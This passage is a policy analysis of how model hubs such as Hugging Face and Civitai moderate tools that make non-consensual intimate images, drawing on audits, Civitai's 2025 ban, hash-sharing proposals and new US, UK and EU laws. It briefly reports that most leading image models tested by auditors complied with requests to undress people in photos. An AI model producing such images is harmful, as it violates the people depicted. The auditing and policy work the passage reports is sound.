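A report requires someone to see the harm, object to it and complain. An image-editing app can have thousands of users without one who does all three. A user who makes a fake nude of a classmate has no reason to report the app, and users who only remove backgrounds don't know how others use it. The classmate would object, but she may never learn which app he used, or that the picture exists.

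Suppose that 1,000 people visit an app. If a share v of them see something objectionable, and a share r of those people report it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − v × r)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If 1 percent of visitors see the harm and 1 percent of those report it, the chance of a report is about 10 percent. If the app instead displays everyone's pictures in a gallery, so that half of the visitors see the harm, the chance rises to more than 99 percent, even though people are no more willing to complain. The app that no-mad flagged had such a gallery, but most image editors show a picture only to the person who requested it.

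A public hub's openness therefore helps less with moderating apps than with moderating adapters. Members can catch an adapter with an incriminating name, but they cannot see what people do with a general-purpose image editor, whose page may look innocent.

But some of the harmful content was in plain view, and any visitor could have reported it. Bouchaud and Semenzin found apps openly designed to undress people, and user posts that compared such services on quality and price. Perhaps the people who looked for this content did not want to report it, or perhaps someone did and nobody acted. In the celebrity case, Hugging Face had the exact addresses of the models and still left some up, so more reports alone would not have been enough.

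### Who watches, and who answers to whom

By Ostrom's principle of monitoring, Hugging Face does best at protecting the people who download its files. Its partner Protect AI scans models for malicious code and shows users the results before they download anything, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The company therefore does not wait for complaints about malicious code. Almost none of the developers whose apps AI Forensics examined had added an equivalent check to protect the people in the pictures.

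Reports about models and apps on Hugging Face are public, so anyone can read a complaint and see whether the owner replied. This gives users one useful way to hold owners to account, but it depends on other people reading the reports. Most models on the site attract no discussion, so the owner may be the only person likely to read a report about their model.

The staff are harder to hold to account. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that the company deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. A co-founder deleted one himself, citing impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden, then the American president, stayed up. The company may have had a good reason for each decision, but users had no elected official or independent court to ask for an explanation.

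Journalists and auditors found the most serious problems. They are somewhat independent of the company and care more about victims than a typical user does. But they check only occasionally and are not accountable to the users or the people in the pictures.

### Penalties on paper and in practice

Hugging Face's range of penalties looks much like Ostrom's graduated sanctions. Staff can make a page less visible before they block access to it, and no-mad's notice gave the owner an easy way to get the penalty lifted. This is fair to careless developers, since someone who built an ordinary image editor without thinking about abuse may need only a warning and some advice on filters. The policy also lets staff skip the early steps for clear violations, which are "subject to immediate action" in the wording ConductAtlas reproduces.

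The system is much vaguer about repeated offences. ConductAtlas finds no thresholds in the policy for moving from one penalty to the next. The uploaders in the celebrity case lost some files but kept their accounts. If an uploader loses ten of 100 such files, he keeps the other 90 and all his followers, so he has little reason to stop. A record of past warnings, similar to Castellón's book of fines, would help moderators distinguish repeat offenders from people who made a single mistake.

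Two of the middle steps also depend on the owner's agreement, because the company asks the owner to gate a model or make it private. A developer who cares about their reputation on the site will probably comply, but someone who built an app to undress people will not, so the company can stop them only by disabling the app.

Even the power to disable a page does not reach everyone responsible for misuse. When an app is a general-purpose editor, the person who misuses it is a visitor, but the penalty falls on the developer. Disabling the page still reduces access, but the visitor can switch to another app and faces no greater risk for his own conduct.

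### How cheaply people can settle a dispute

The system gives users and developers a low-cost, local way to resolve disagreements, as Ostrom recommended. Complaining is free, and the two sides can often settle the matter on the page without involving staff. This works well for problems like a mislabelled model or a missing warning.

The ordinary way to report an app suits a victim much less well, because she would have to start a public discussion about a tool someone had used to make a fake nude image of her. ConductAtlas' *Reports are subject to Content Policy* (2026) quotes a clause under which her report is itself community content and must follow the site's rules. The clause discourages abusive or false reports, but it may not reassure a frightened teenager. She can email the company instead if she knows which app to report.

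The policy is more specific about copyright. A rights holder can send a takedown notice, the uploader can contest it, and the rights holder then has 14 US business days to take legal action. For other complaints, such as a woman's complaint about a picture of her, ConductAtlas found a promise to respond but no deadline.

A better procedure for victims would be private, require no account, and set a deadline for a first decision. Hugging Face could hide an app while it investigated and restore it quickly if the complaint proved wrong. Some complaints would be malicious, so the developer would still need a quick appeal.

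### An automatic test for apps

In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype to look for apps that can undress people in photos. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) explain that flagging every explicit image would be too broad, since adults may make such images consensually. Their method checks whether the output is sexual and whether the face still matches the one in the original photo. Open-source software can already perform both checks.

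Most of the popular image-editing apps on Hugging Face can probably be tested automatically. Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 83 percent of the 55 most "trending" ones (about 46) use the same framework, Gradio, which lets another program operate nearly any app built with it. They were responding to the objection that automatic testing is impossible because each app runs whatever code its developer wrote. When the auditors ran their system on the site, it found several apps capable of undressing people in images.

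The auditors acknowledge that the method can fail. Someone has to decide how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and a picture can be degrading without containing nudity. The method also needs an original photograph for comparison, so it does not cover celebrity images that an app generates without one. The auditors published no error rates, so the prototype is good evidence that automatic testing is possible, but not that it is accurate enough to trigger penalties without human review.

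A positive result also would not prove that the developer meant harm. Seven of the nine leading models did what the auditors asked, so deleting every app that failed such a test could remove much of the site's ordinary photo editing. Requiring the developer to add a check on the output would be more proportionate, and the company could disable the app if the developer refused.

Suppose each app had a filter that stopped 90 percent of attempts to sexualise a person in the picture and wrongly blocked 2 percent of everything else. Applied to the requests that AI Forensics recorded, it would stop about 590 of the 655 attempts and wrongly block about nine of the other 426. It would act before the picture is made, without anyone having to complain. It would not affect people who download the model and run it at home, though they need more skill and suitable hardware.

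### What to ask of volunteers

Volunteers are good at judgments that require knowledge of a project. GitHub (2021) relies on the people who run a project to moderate it, and argues that the project's members often know best what belongs there. On Hugging Face, volunteers like these could spot a false description, a missing warning or a fine-tune whose licence does not match its base model. They could do this better with more authority. For example, Hugging Face could let several trusted users jointly apply a warning label without the owner's consent.

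Volunteers should not have to search for sexual images of children, or decide whether a stranger consented to a picture. Even the auditors, who do this work professionally, used an AI model to sort the requests so that their team would see fewer of them. Private complaints, account bans and appeals also need paid staff, because staff can protect a victim's identity and the company can discipline them for misconduct.

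| Task | Best suited to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting descriptions, warnings and licences | Volunteers | They know the models and can see the pages |
| Finding openly abusive models and posts | Volunteers and software | The evidence is public, but few visitors may object |
| Testing what image-editing apps can do | Software, with staff to review the results | Users see only their own pictures |
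| Blocking abusive pictures as people request them | Software | A report would come too late |
| Handling victims' complaints, bans and appeals | Paid staff | The work needs privacy, consistency and authority |

Hugging Face's size only partly excuses inaction, because staff could test the trending image editors without testing every app. If testing an app took five minutes, one employee would need 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work, to test all 1.5 million. Testing the 55 trending image editors would take less than five hours.

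## What happened when Civitai tightened its rules?

In May 2025 the image-model hub Civitai banned every model that depicted a real person. It went much further than Hugging Face, which mostly waits for complaints about individual pages. Critics of hub rules often object that banning material from one site only moves it to another. Civitai's ban is the best-documented test of that objection so far.

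### Adapters of real people before the ban

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that by December 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total. The tag was misleading, since one woman depicted by a model with this tag had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of 2,083 models of identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai, 96 percent depicted women.

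Wagner and Cetinic (2025) reached a similar total using a different method in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. They surveyed 221,304 adapters and similar add-on files on Civitai in January 2025 and found that 33,804 (15.27 percent) carried the site's "person of interest" flag, which marks models of real people.

A fairly small group made most of these models. Hawkins and colleagues traced the "Celebrity" models to 2,804 accounts. About half of these accounts (1,397) had uploaded only one model each, and the other half had uploaded 96 percent of the total. One account had uploaded 975. Civitai could have slowed the uploads by warning or suspending its busiest uploaders, but instead it ran a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models. The makers' main reward was probably status, since users' tips for all these models came to only about $1,500.

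Many of the adapters broke no rule, because Civitai's terms forbade sexual or suggestive pictures of real people on the site but did not forbid adapters that could produce them on someone's own computer. Civitai was stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models meant for making child sexual abuse material. This suggests Civitai could enforce a rule when it looked for violations itself.

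The number of new "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. In the study, 44 percent of the FLUX adapters uploaded to Civitai that month depicted identifiable people.

### Paid requests

In 2023 Civitai began letting users post "bounties", requests for a model or picture with a reward in the site's virtual currency. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at the time that at least one bounty targeted a private person with no significant presence online.

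*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025, including 323 requests for depictions of real people, 289 of them women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but that is probably an undercount, because the researchers' software read only the titles and descriptions of requests with explicit pictures. An innocent-looking request could also produce an adapter that other people later used for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

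Bounties paid about $5 to $6 on average. At that rate, filling all 323 requests would have earned less than $2,000 in total, although some requesters also paid people outside the site. When a violation earns this little, even a modest penalty might deter people if the site applies it reliably.

In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for content depicting real people, but Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests on the site when they wrote their paper. The site also had a notice for these pages, which limited the results to non-sexual, non-commercial use and told the person depicted how to ask for removal. The notice mattered most on sexual requests, but it appeared on only 58 percent of them, compared with 86 percent of non-sexual ones.

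Some users objected on their own initiative. When several people questioned the ethics of one request, the requester replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Neither the objectors nor Civitai could check whether this was true or whether she had agreed.

### The new rules of April and May 2025

On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of content, including depictions of incest and self-harm. It did not yet ban models of real people, but it made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money from them. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the changes followed pressure from card payment processors.

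The changes did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users on 20 May that they would soon be unable to pay by card, and the processor left a day earlier than announced. Civitai said that some payment companies consider AI sites with adult content high-risk even when the content is legal and moderated. When users asked why it did not reverse the April rules, Civitai replied that other processors would not begin talks unless those rules were in place.

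On 22 May Civitai banned all depictions of real people, sexual or not, including politicians, private individuals and film characters with a recognisable actor's face. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing NCII that President Trump had signed that week. Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might allow some models of real people to return.

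The payment problem lasted for months. In October, Civitai (2025) announced card payments on a separate site without adult content, while its main site kept its adult material and used a different currency.

### Where the banned models went

Users began copying Civitai's models before the ban. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, reported that more than 100 people had joined a chat server for archiving them. But Civitai removed many models sooner than the group expected, and one member wrote that "many thousands" could no longer be saved. In another chat group, a prolific maker of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) complained that the removal had affected him.

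Later in 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted files to trace more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000. That is more than the December figure of 34,439, but five more months at 2,400 a month would account for most of the difference.

About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face. This is a minimum for how many survived, since people could have put copies on other sites or kept them on their own disks. The surviving models could also account for much more than a tenth of the deleted models' use if users saved the most popular ones first. In the data from Hawkins and colleagues, the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models made up 0.3 percent of the total but received almost 10 percent of the downloads.

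There is good evidence that committed users found the copies. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a large anonymous forum, found that 98.7 percent of the adult models shared there came through a single archive site. Hugging Face or Civitai had originally hosted nearly all of them, and 63 percent of the archived models had disappeared from their original site at least once. But a study of what people share on a forum cannot count those who looked for a deleted model and gave up.

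*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in posts about models and tools on the same forum in July and August 2025, and suggested that Civitai's ban had displaced some of this activity. The timing better fits TensorArt's July restrictions on celebrity models, which 404 Media reported. People may also have posted more because the models had become harder to find, which would be a sign that the bans were having some effect.

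*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) provides the strongest evidence of displacement. It tracked several sites through the spring of 2025, when Congress passed the Take It Down Act, a leading deepfake site closed and Civitai changed its rules. Activity moved between sites and did not slow overall. In five of the seven cases, the sections for sexual deepfakes grew faster than other sections of the same site, so a general rise in visitors does not explain the growth.

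That result is bad news for anyone who hoped the bans would quickly shrink these communities. It is less informative about Civitai's ban, because three things happened within a few weeks and the closure of a large site would have sent its users elsewhere anyway. The study also measured activity on websites where the most committed people gather. A teenager who once found an adapter on Civitai and made pictures of a classmate might never have posted on such a site, so the data would not show whether he stopped.

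### What the archive figures count

In September 2026 Wang and colleagues reported that, of 23,947 models advertised for restricted purposes on eight hubs, 40.76 percent were copies that one hub had taken from another and 11.99 percent were still available after a ban. Both percentages depend heavily on one archive, the only one of the eight hubs without a published content policy, so they may be weaker evidence than they seem that bans fail on a large scale.

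| Group of models | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copies from another hub, all eight hubs | 9,760 of 23,947 | 40.8% |
| Copies from another hub, without the archive | 1,442 of 15,629 | 9.2% |
| Removed by Civitai but available through the archive, as a share of the archive's models | 997 of 8,318 | 12.0% |
| The same models as a share of all those found | 997 of 23,947 | 4.2% |

Every model on the archive is a copy, so excluding the archive lowers the proportion of copies from two in five to one in eleven. The 11.99 percent is a share of the archive's models only. Wang and colleagues also counted each copy separately, so an adapter on both Civitai and the archive appears twice in the total of 23,947.

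The archive is meant to preserve deleted models, but of the 5,728 Civitai models it listed, Civitai had removed only 997. The other 83 percent were apparently still available on Civitai.

Wang and colleagues describe a "mass migration" to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first set of new rules. Their percentages imply that the archive gained at least 570 of these models from Civitai that day. The timing strongly suggests that the new rules prompted the copying. But hundreds of developers are unlikely to have all decided to move on the same day, and a few people could have used software to copy the models without asking the developers.

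The number of new models in this category on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is evidence against a mass departure, since developers who moved should have uploaded less there, but it also gives no sign that the rules discouraged uploads. Most of the models involved sexualised poses, which Civitai still allowed, so their makers had little reason to stop or leave. The figures are also almost no help in judging the ban on models of real people. That ban came near the end of May, and the researchers, who collected data until May 2026, could not have found models that Civitai had already deleted.

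Only 935 of the 23,947 models depicted real people. Wang and colleagues searched for words that advertise a restricted use, so they would have missed the many copies on Hugging Face that did not mention what they were for. The 935 models therefore cannot be compared with the 50,000 that Civitai deleted to show that the ban eliminated 98 percent of them.

### How to tell displacement from reduction

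Suppose that downloads of a banned kind of model fall by F on the hub that bans it and rise by R on other sites, beyond any rise that would have happened anyway. The share of use displaced is

D = R / F,

and the real reduction is F − R. The "Celebrity" models on Civitai averaged about 570,000 downloads a month up to December 2024. If the ban ended all of these and other sites gained 170,000, D would be about 30 percent, and there would be 400,000 fewer downloads a month. Nobody has published a figure for R, and the number of surviving copies is a poor substitute for it, because a copy may have thousands of users or none.

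Download counts alone would not answer the question, because someone who saved an adapter before the ban can keep using it for years without downloading it again. The table lists measurements that together would give a better answer.

| What to measure | If users mostly moved | If use fell |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly downloads of the same files on every hub | Other hubs gain about as much as Civitai loses | The combined total falls |
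| New adapters of people whom no earlier adapter depicted | They appear elsewhere at about the old rate | They become rarer |
| Models of real people compared with models of fictional characters | Both follow the same trend across all sites | Models of real people decline by comparison |
| Victims' reports, allowing for changes in how many victims come forward | No lasting change | A lasting fall |

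New adapters may be the most informative of these. An archive can preserve only adapters that people have already made. If losing Civitai's audience, leaderboard and tips discouraged people from making new ones, the ban would have protected women who were not yet targets, even if every old file survived.

The comparison with fictional characters would help rule out other causes. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an article by a Civitai user, reported that people published 5.50 million images on the site in June 2025, down from 6.15 million in March. Part of this 11 percent fall may reflect the ban on depicting real people. But Civitai had also restricted other content and lost the ability to take card payments, and the count includes all images.

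Civitai and Hugging Face already hold much of the necessary data and could give independent researchers monthly download counts for the banned files, without names or accounts. Without those counts, we can conclude only that the ban made thousands of models harder to get, at least for a time, but did not stop committed users, who found copies or other sites. Because the harm from NCII is cumulative, reduced access could still have spared many people, though nobody knows how many.

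### A shared list of banned files

Ostrom's eighth design principle, nested enterprises, addresses problems too large for one local group, such as sharing a river among several canals. Civitai could decide what to host, but it had no influence over what Hugging Face accepted the following week. This principle has the weakest evidence of the eight, but it fits displacement best.

Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share identifiers for banned models and tell one another when they remove something. The usual identifier is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash. Civitai already calculated a hash for each file, and the list that led 404 Media to the copies on Hugging Face included these hashes. Hugging Face could have checked new uploads against them.

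Wagner and Cetinic mention a similar system for pictures, StopNCII, which lets people create hashes of their own intimate images so that participating sites can detect and block them. For a list of banned models, however, the hub that removes an adapter would need to submit the hash, because the person depicted usually does not have the file.

A hash identifies only exact copies, so it wouldn't detect a new adapter of the same woman, which someone can make from as few as 20 photographs. It would work best against bulk copying, which seems to be how most of the banned models spread.

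The archive has no published removal procedure and would probably not join such a scheme, but if Hugging Face adopted the shared list, the archive's links to any listed files there would stop working. About a quarter of the archive's restricted models (2,099 of 8,318) had files stored on Hugging Face, which Wang and colleagues traced to just 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the collections that held these files had an empty description or none at all, so Hugging Face could inspect large collections that lack a description.

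### Who would run the list

Hugging Face has the most reach, but controlling the list would give one company, perhaps soon a part of Nvidia, influence over what its competitors host. Payment companies could make hubs join, but they have no obligation to the people who make or appear in the models. An independent charity would be a better choice, with a board that includes hubs, developers and NCII victims. Hubs could pay for it in proportion to their traffic, which would satisfy Ostrom's principle that contributions should match benefits.

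Under a nested arrangement, each hub would keep its own rules. An entry on the list would state which hub had removed the file and why, and other hubs would decide whether their rules called for the same response. The hubs could start with likenesses of real people, which all seven hubs with published policies restrict. Intellectual property infringement should stay off the list at first, because companies would have a strong commercial reason to fill it with disputed claims about cartoon characters, which would take reviewers' time away from complaints about NCII.

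The list should be confidential, because a public catalogue of banned models would help people find them. Outside auditors could check samples of the entries to make sure hubs were not using the list against competitors or critics.

### The risk of wrongful bans

A shared list makes mistakes more harmful. If Civitai wrongly deletes a model today, its maker can publish it on another hub. If the deletion goes on a list that every hub follows automatically, the model disappears from all of them. Some of the deletions in May 2025 were debatable. 404 Media found that two of the banned models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well have wanted them for satire.

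Software would make many mistakes if hubs let it add entries without review. When Wang and colleagues checked their classifier against human judgement, about 88 percent of its harmful labels were correct. If the other 12 percent were on harmless models, a list of all 23,947 would include about 2,800 of them. Simple word searches would be worse. Kamachee and colleagues found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for terms associated with abusive images, but they warned that a single term does not prove what a model is for.

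The number of hubs that must agree also matters. Suppose that seven hubs each review a file independently, and that each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly banning a harmless one. If one ban is enough to remove it everywhere, the chance of a wrongful removal is

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8 percent.

This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the least tolerant hub decides for everyone. If removal required bans from two hubs, the chance of wrongly removing a model would fall to about 0.2 percent, but more abusive models would stay up. If each hub has a 50 percent chance of recognising an abusive model, requiring a second ban lowers the chance of removing it from 99 to 94 percent. In practice, hubs would often make the same mistakes, especially if they used the same software, so a second ban would offer less protection against wrongful removal than these figures suggest.

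The hubs could combine the two rules. A single report that a model depicts a real person without her consent could hide the model on every hub for a few days, while permanent removal would need a second hub's agreement or a decision by the charity's staff. The hubs should tell the uploader the reason and allow an appeal. Civitai seems to have handled this badly. *Beyond the Peak* criticizes the site for removing models without notice or explanation, which left their makers guessing what they had done wrong.

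Consent would need its own procedure. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs require evidence of consent before they host a model of a real person. The charity could confirm consent privately with the person depicted and tell every hub the result, so an actor who wanted to license his likeness would have to prove his consent only once. If he later changed his mind, the charity could notify all the hubs the same way, but it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

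## Do the norms hold without outside pressure?

Civitai banned models of real people only while it was trying to satisfy payment companies, and Hugging Face deleted some models of celebrities only after a journalist sent it links to them. Each hub wrote its own rule, but outsiders pushed it to act. If that is the usual pattern, apparent self-government may be a response to the threat of bad publicity, lost business or new laws.

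### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careful companies suffered for accidents at others. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, responded with a voluntary code called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt it to stay in the association.

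The code listed more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and dealing with neighbours. It required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company chose its own targets, graded its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association. Nobody from outside had to check them. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

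King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the code worked. Some scholars expected members to improve faster than other companies because they would learn from one another, absorb new values and be embarrassed to lag. Others expected companies to join to improve their reputation and then do little.

The test used a federal register in which American factories must report their toxic emissions. It covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each factory was above or below that level. They counted a company as improving if its factories' emissions fell relative to that level.

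Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen real progress and might have credited the code.

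King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A heavy polluter could join to improve its image and adopt the code on paper without paying to follow it. The code made this easier by making good and bad companies look alike. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no similar code with penalties in the same industry to compare this one with. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

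Nuclear power provides a partial comparison. Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, and judged it highly successful. The institute dealt with fewer companies, and they competed less. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of an operator, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

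By 2002 the chemical industry was saying that it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective codes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

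Outside pressure may also explain why such codes exist. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and the government distrusted or considered unsafe.

### A shared reputation is easier to fake than a fishery

The chemical companies were protecting their common reputation. King and Lenox point out that this differs from protecting a fishery, because a trade association can repair a reputation by changing what people think without changing what its members do.

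Open-weight developers are in a similar position to the chemical companies. They can defend their shared freedom to publish models by preventing misuse or by persuading politicians that misuse is rare, and persuading them is cheaper.

Some norms in these communities seem to hold without outside threats. Debian's volunteers wrote their own constitution, and members of r/LocalLLaMA challenge suspicious test results and warn one another about malicious files. The members themselves benefit from these norms. The evidence that norms need outside pressure comes mostly from cases where the victims are outsiders, such as people who live near a chemical plant or women depicted in non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

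### Senator Hassan's letter to Hugging Face

On 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its audit, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. Hassan, the senior minority-party member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked what checks image-editing apps had to pass before going public, how many apps the company had found that could make NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked how Hugging Face, app operators and model developers divided responsibility for preventing misuse, and how people depicted in such images could notify the company.

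Hassan cites WIRED's report that the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers adopt, and said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole site. The second claim became harder to defend in August, when AI Forensics built its prototype for testing apps automatically.

Hassan asked for answers by 20 August. Hugging Face does not appear to have published any, and such a letter does not oblige it to. Pressure that depends on publicity tends to produce a single round of removals. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June that the company had removed some of the tools journalists found in 2025 but still hosted many others.

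### What American and British law requires

The Take It Down Act became American law in May 2025, and since 19 May 2026 it has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. A hub that counts as a platform would have to delete a sample picture from a model's page, but could keep hosting the model that produced the picture. ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* notes that American and British regulators have concentrated on images people have already posted.

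Congress may go further. In June, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would require platforms to remove AI-generated likenesses of people who had not licensed them (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The bill is not yet law.

In Britain, it has been an offence since 29 June under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for creating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The law covers a tool if a reasonable person would consider it to be for that use, so an ordinary image editor is not automatically illegal. A developer who took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use has a defence.

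A site that stores such a tool for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the tool was and removes it promptly after finding out. Hugging Face previously risked only criticism if it left a reported app online, but a clear report may now give it the knowledge that makes continued hosting a crime.

The rule does much less about tools that nobody reports. A hub that never searches for them is safer from prosecution than one that searches, finds some and responds slowly. In early August, five weeks after the offence took effect, AI Forensics was still finding apps on Hugging Face that could digitally undress people. Five weeks is too soon to judge the law. Britain may also find it hard to prosecute a company based abroad.

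The same Act requires platforms to remove NCII within 48 hours of a report and stop people uploading it again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) adds that the government can create a secure list of abusive images for platforms to block. That list would resemble the shared list of banned models that hubs could set up, but for images.

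A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a separate offence for AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. In August, the Act's official text marked this offence as not yet in force.

### The European ban and open models

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

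Nobody may put a system built for either purpose on the European market. The ban also covers a general-purpose image editor if it lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without significant technical changes. Suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, and filtering requests or results. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

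Stan reported the argument that a European ban on apps would miss the tools "upstream on Hugging Face". The final wording partly addresses this by covering any AI system, whether or not its developer intended abuse. An app without filters, running one of the seven models that obeyed AI Forensics' plain request, would probably be illegal. But the ban is aimed at people who put a system on the market, put it into service or use it, and does not mention sites that host someone else's system. A regulator could argue that Hugging Face does more than host the apps, since they run on its machines, but nobody has tested that argument. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, had already raised doubts about enforcement when the European Parliament voted in June.

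The AI Act regulates open models less strictly than closed ones. It exempts most systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from its list of banned practices, so the new ban also applies to open tools. It also excuses developers of open general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

In April AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, warned that the ban could reach too far into open-source AI. It wanted protection for developers who take sensible precautions that someone else then bypasses. Euronews (2026) reported in May that the provisional deal would require companies to build permanent safety blocks into their core software. Nobody can guarantee that a block will be permanent in weights that users are free to retrain. The standard in the final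 text is "reasonable and adequate" measures. If people bypass those measures, the corrections a developer must make depend partly on how it released the system, and the text gives open-source releases as an example.

The ban on general-purpose systems applies only when they can produce the images without "significant technical modification", a phrase that will matter a great deal for open-weight models. Someone can download an adapter and attach it to a base model in minutes, and the regulation's main provisions don't say whether this counts. If regulators decide it does, responsibility will fall mainly on the people who make the adapters. Otherwise, developers of base models may have to anticipate what adapters could do.

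### When an outside rule makes people more selfish

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) found that a weakly enforced rule can replace some of the restraint people already show. The case for legal pressure assumes that a law adds to that restraint.

In the summer of 1998, 112 villagers in rural Colombia, most of whom knew one another, played a game in groups of eight. In each round, every player divided eight months between paid work and gathering firewood from a shared forest. Gathering wood benefited the gatherer, but it eroded the soil and dirtied everyone's water. The group earned the most if each player spent one month gathering. If all of them thought only of themselves, they would each spend six months gathering, and the group would earn about 24 percent of that maximum. Players received their winnings in cash, on average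 slightly more than a day's minimum wage.

For the first eight to eleven rounds, the players could not talk to one another and faced no rule. They spent an average of about 4.4 months gathering, so they were already restraining themselves.

Nine of the 14 groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds, but could not make threats or deals to share the money afterwards. Their gathering fell to an average of 3.5 months and stayed low, and their earnings rose from 370 to 471 points a round.

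The other five groups still could not talk, but they now had a government quota of one month each. A player had a 1 in 16 chance of inspection in each round and lost 100 points for every month over the quota. Someone who took six months therefore faced an expected penalty of only

5 × 100 / 16 ≈ 31 points.

At first the players took the quota seriously, and gathering dropped below two months in the first round under the quota. As they learned how weak the enforcement was, gathering climbed back to an average of 4.1 months in the last three rounds. By then they were earning 366 points a round, compared with 403 in the last three rounds before the quota.

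Gathering had only returned to about its old level, but the players' reasons seemed to have changed. Cardenas and colleagues calculated each player's most profitable choice, given what the others had done, and measured how far below it the player stayed. Players gave up an average of 3.5 months of profitable gathering for the group's sake just before the quota, but only 1.7 months by the end. In the groups that could talk, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 months.

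One of the five quota groups became much more cooperative and earned 641 points a round. In the other four, players ended up almost entirely selfish, and their earnings fell from 373 to 296. One exception among only five groups is a good reason for caution. The experiment also did not test a strictly enforced quota, or one that players could discuss or help write. Cardenas and colleagues suggest that rules developed with local groups might avoid the problem.

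Later evidence is mixed. Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in which Colombian farmers received temporary payments for conservation. When the payments stopped, the farmers contributed at least as much as they had before. But a payment may affect people differently from a quota backed by fines.

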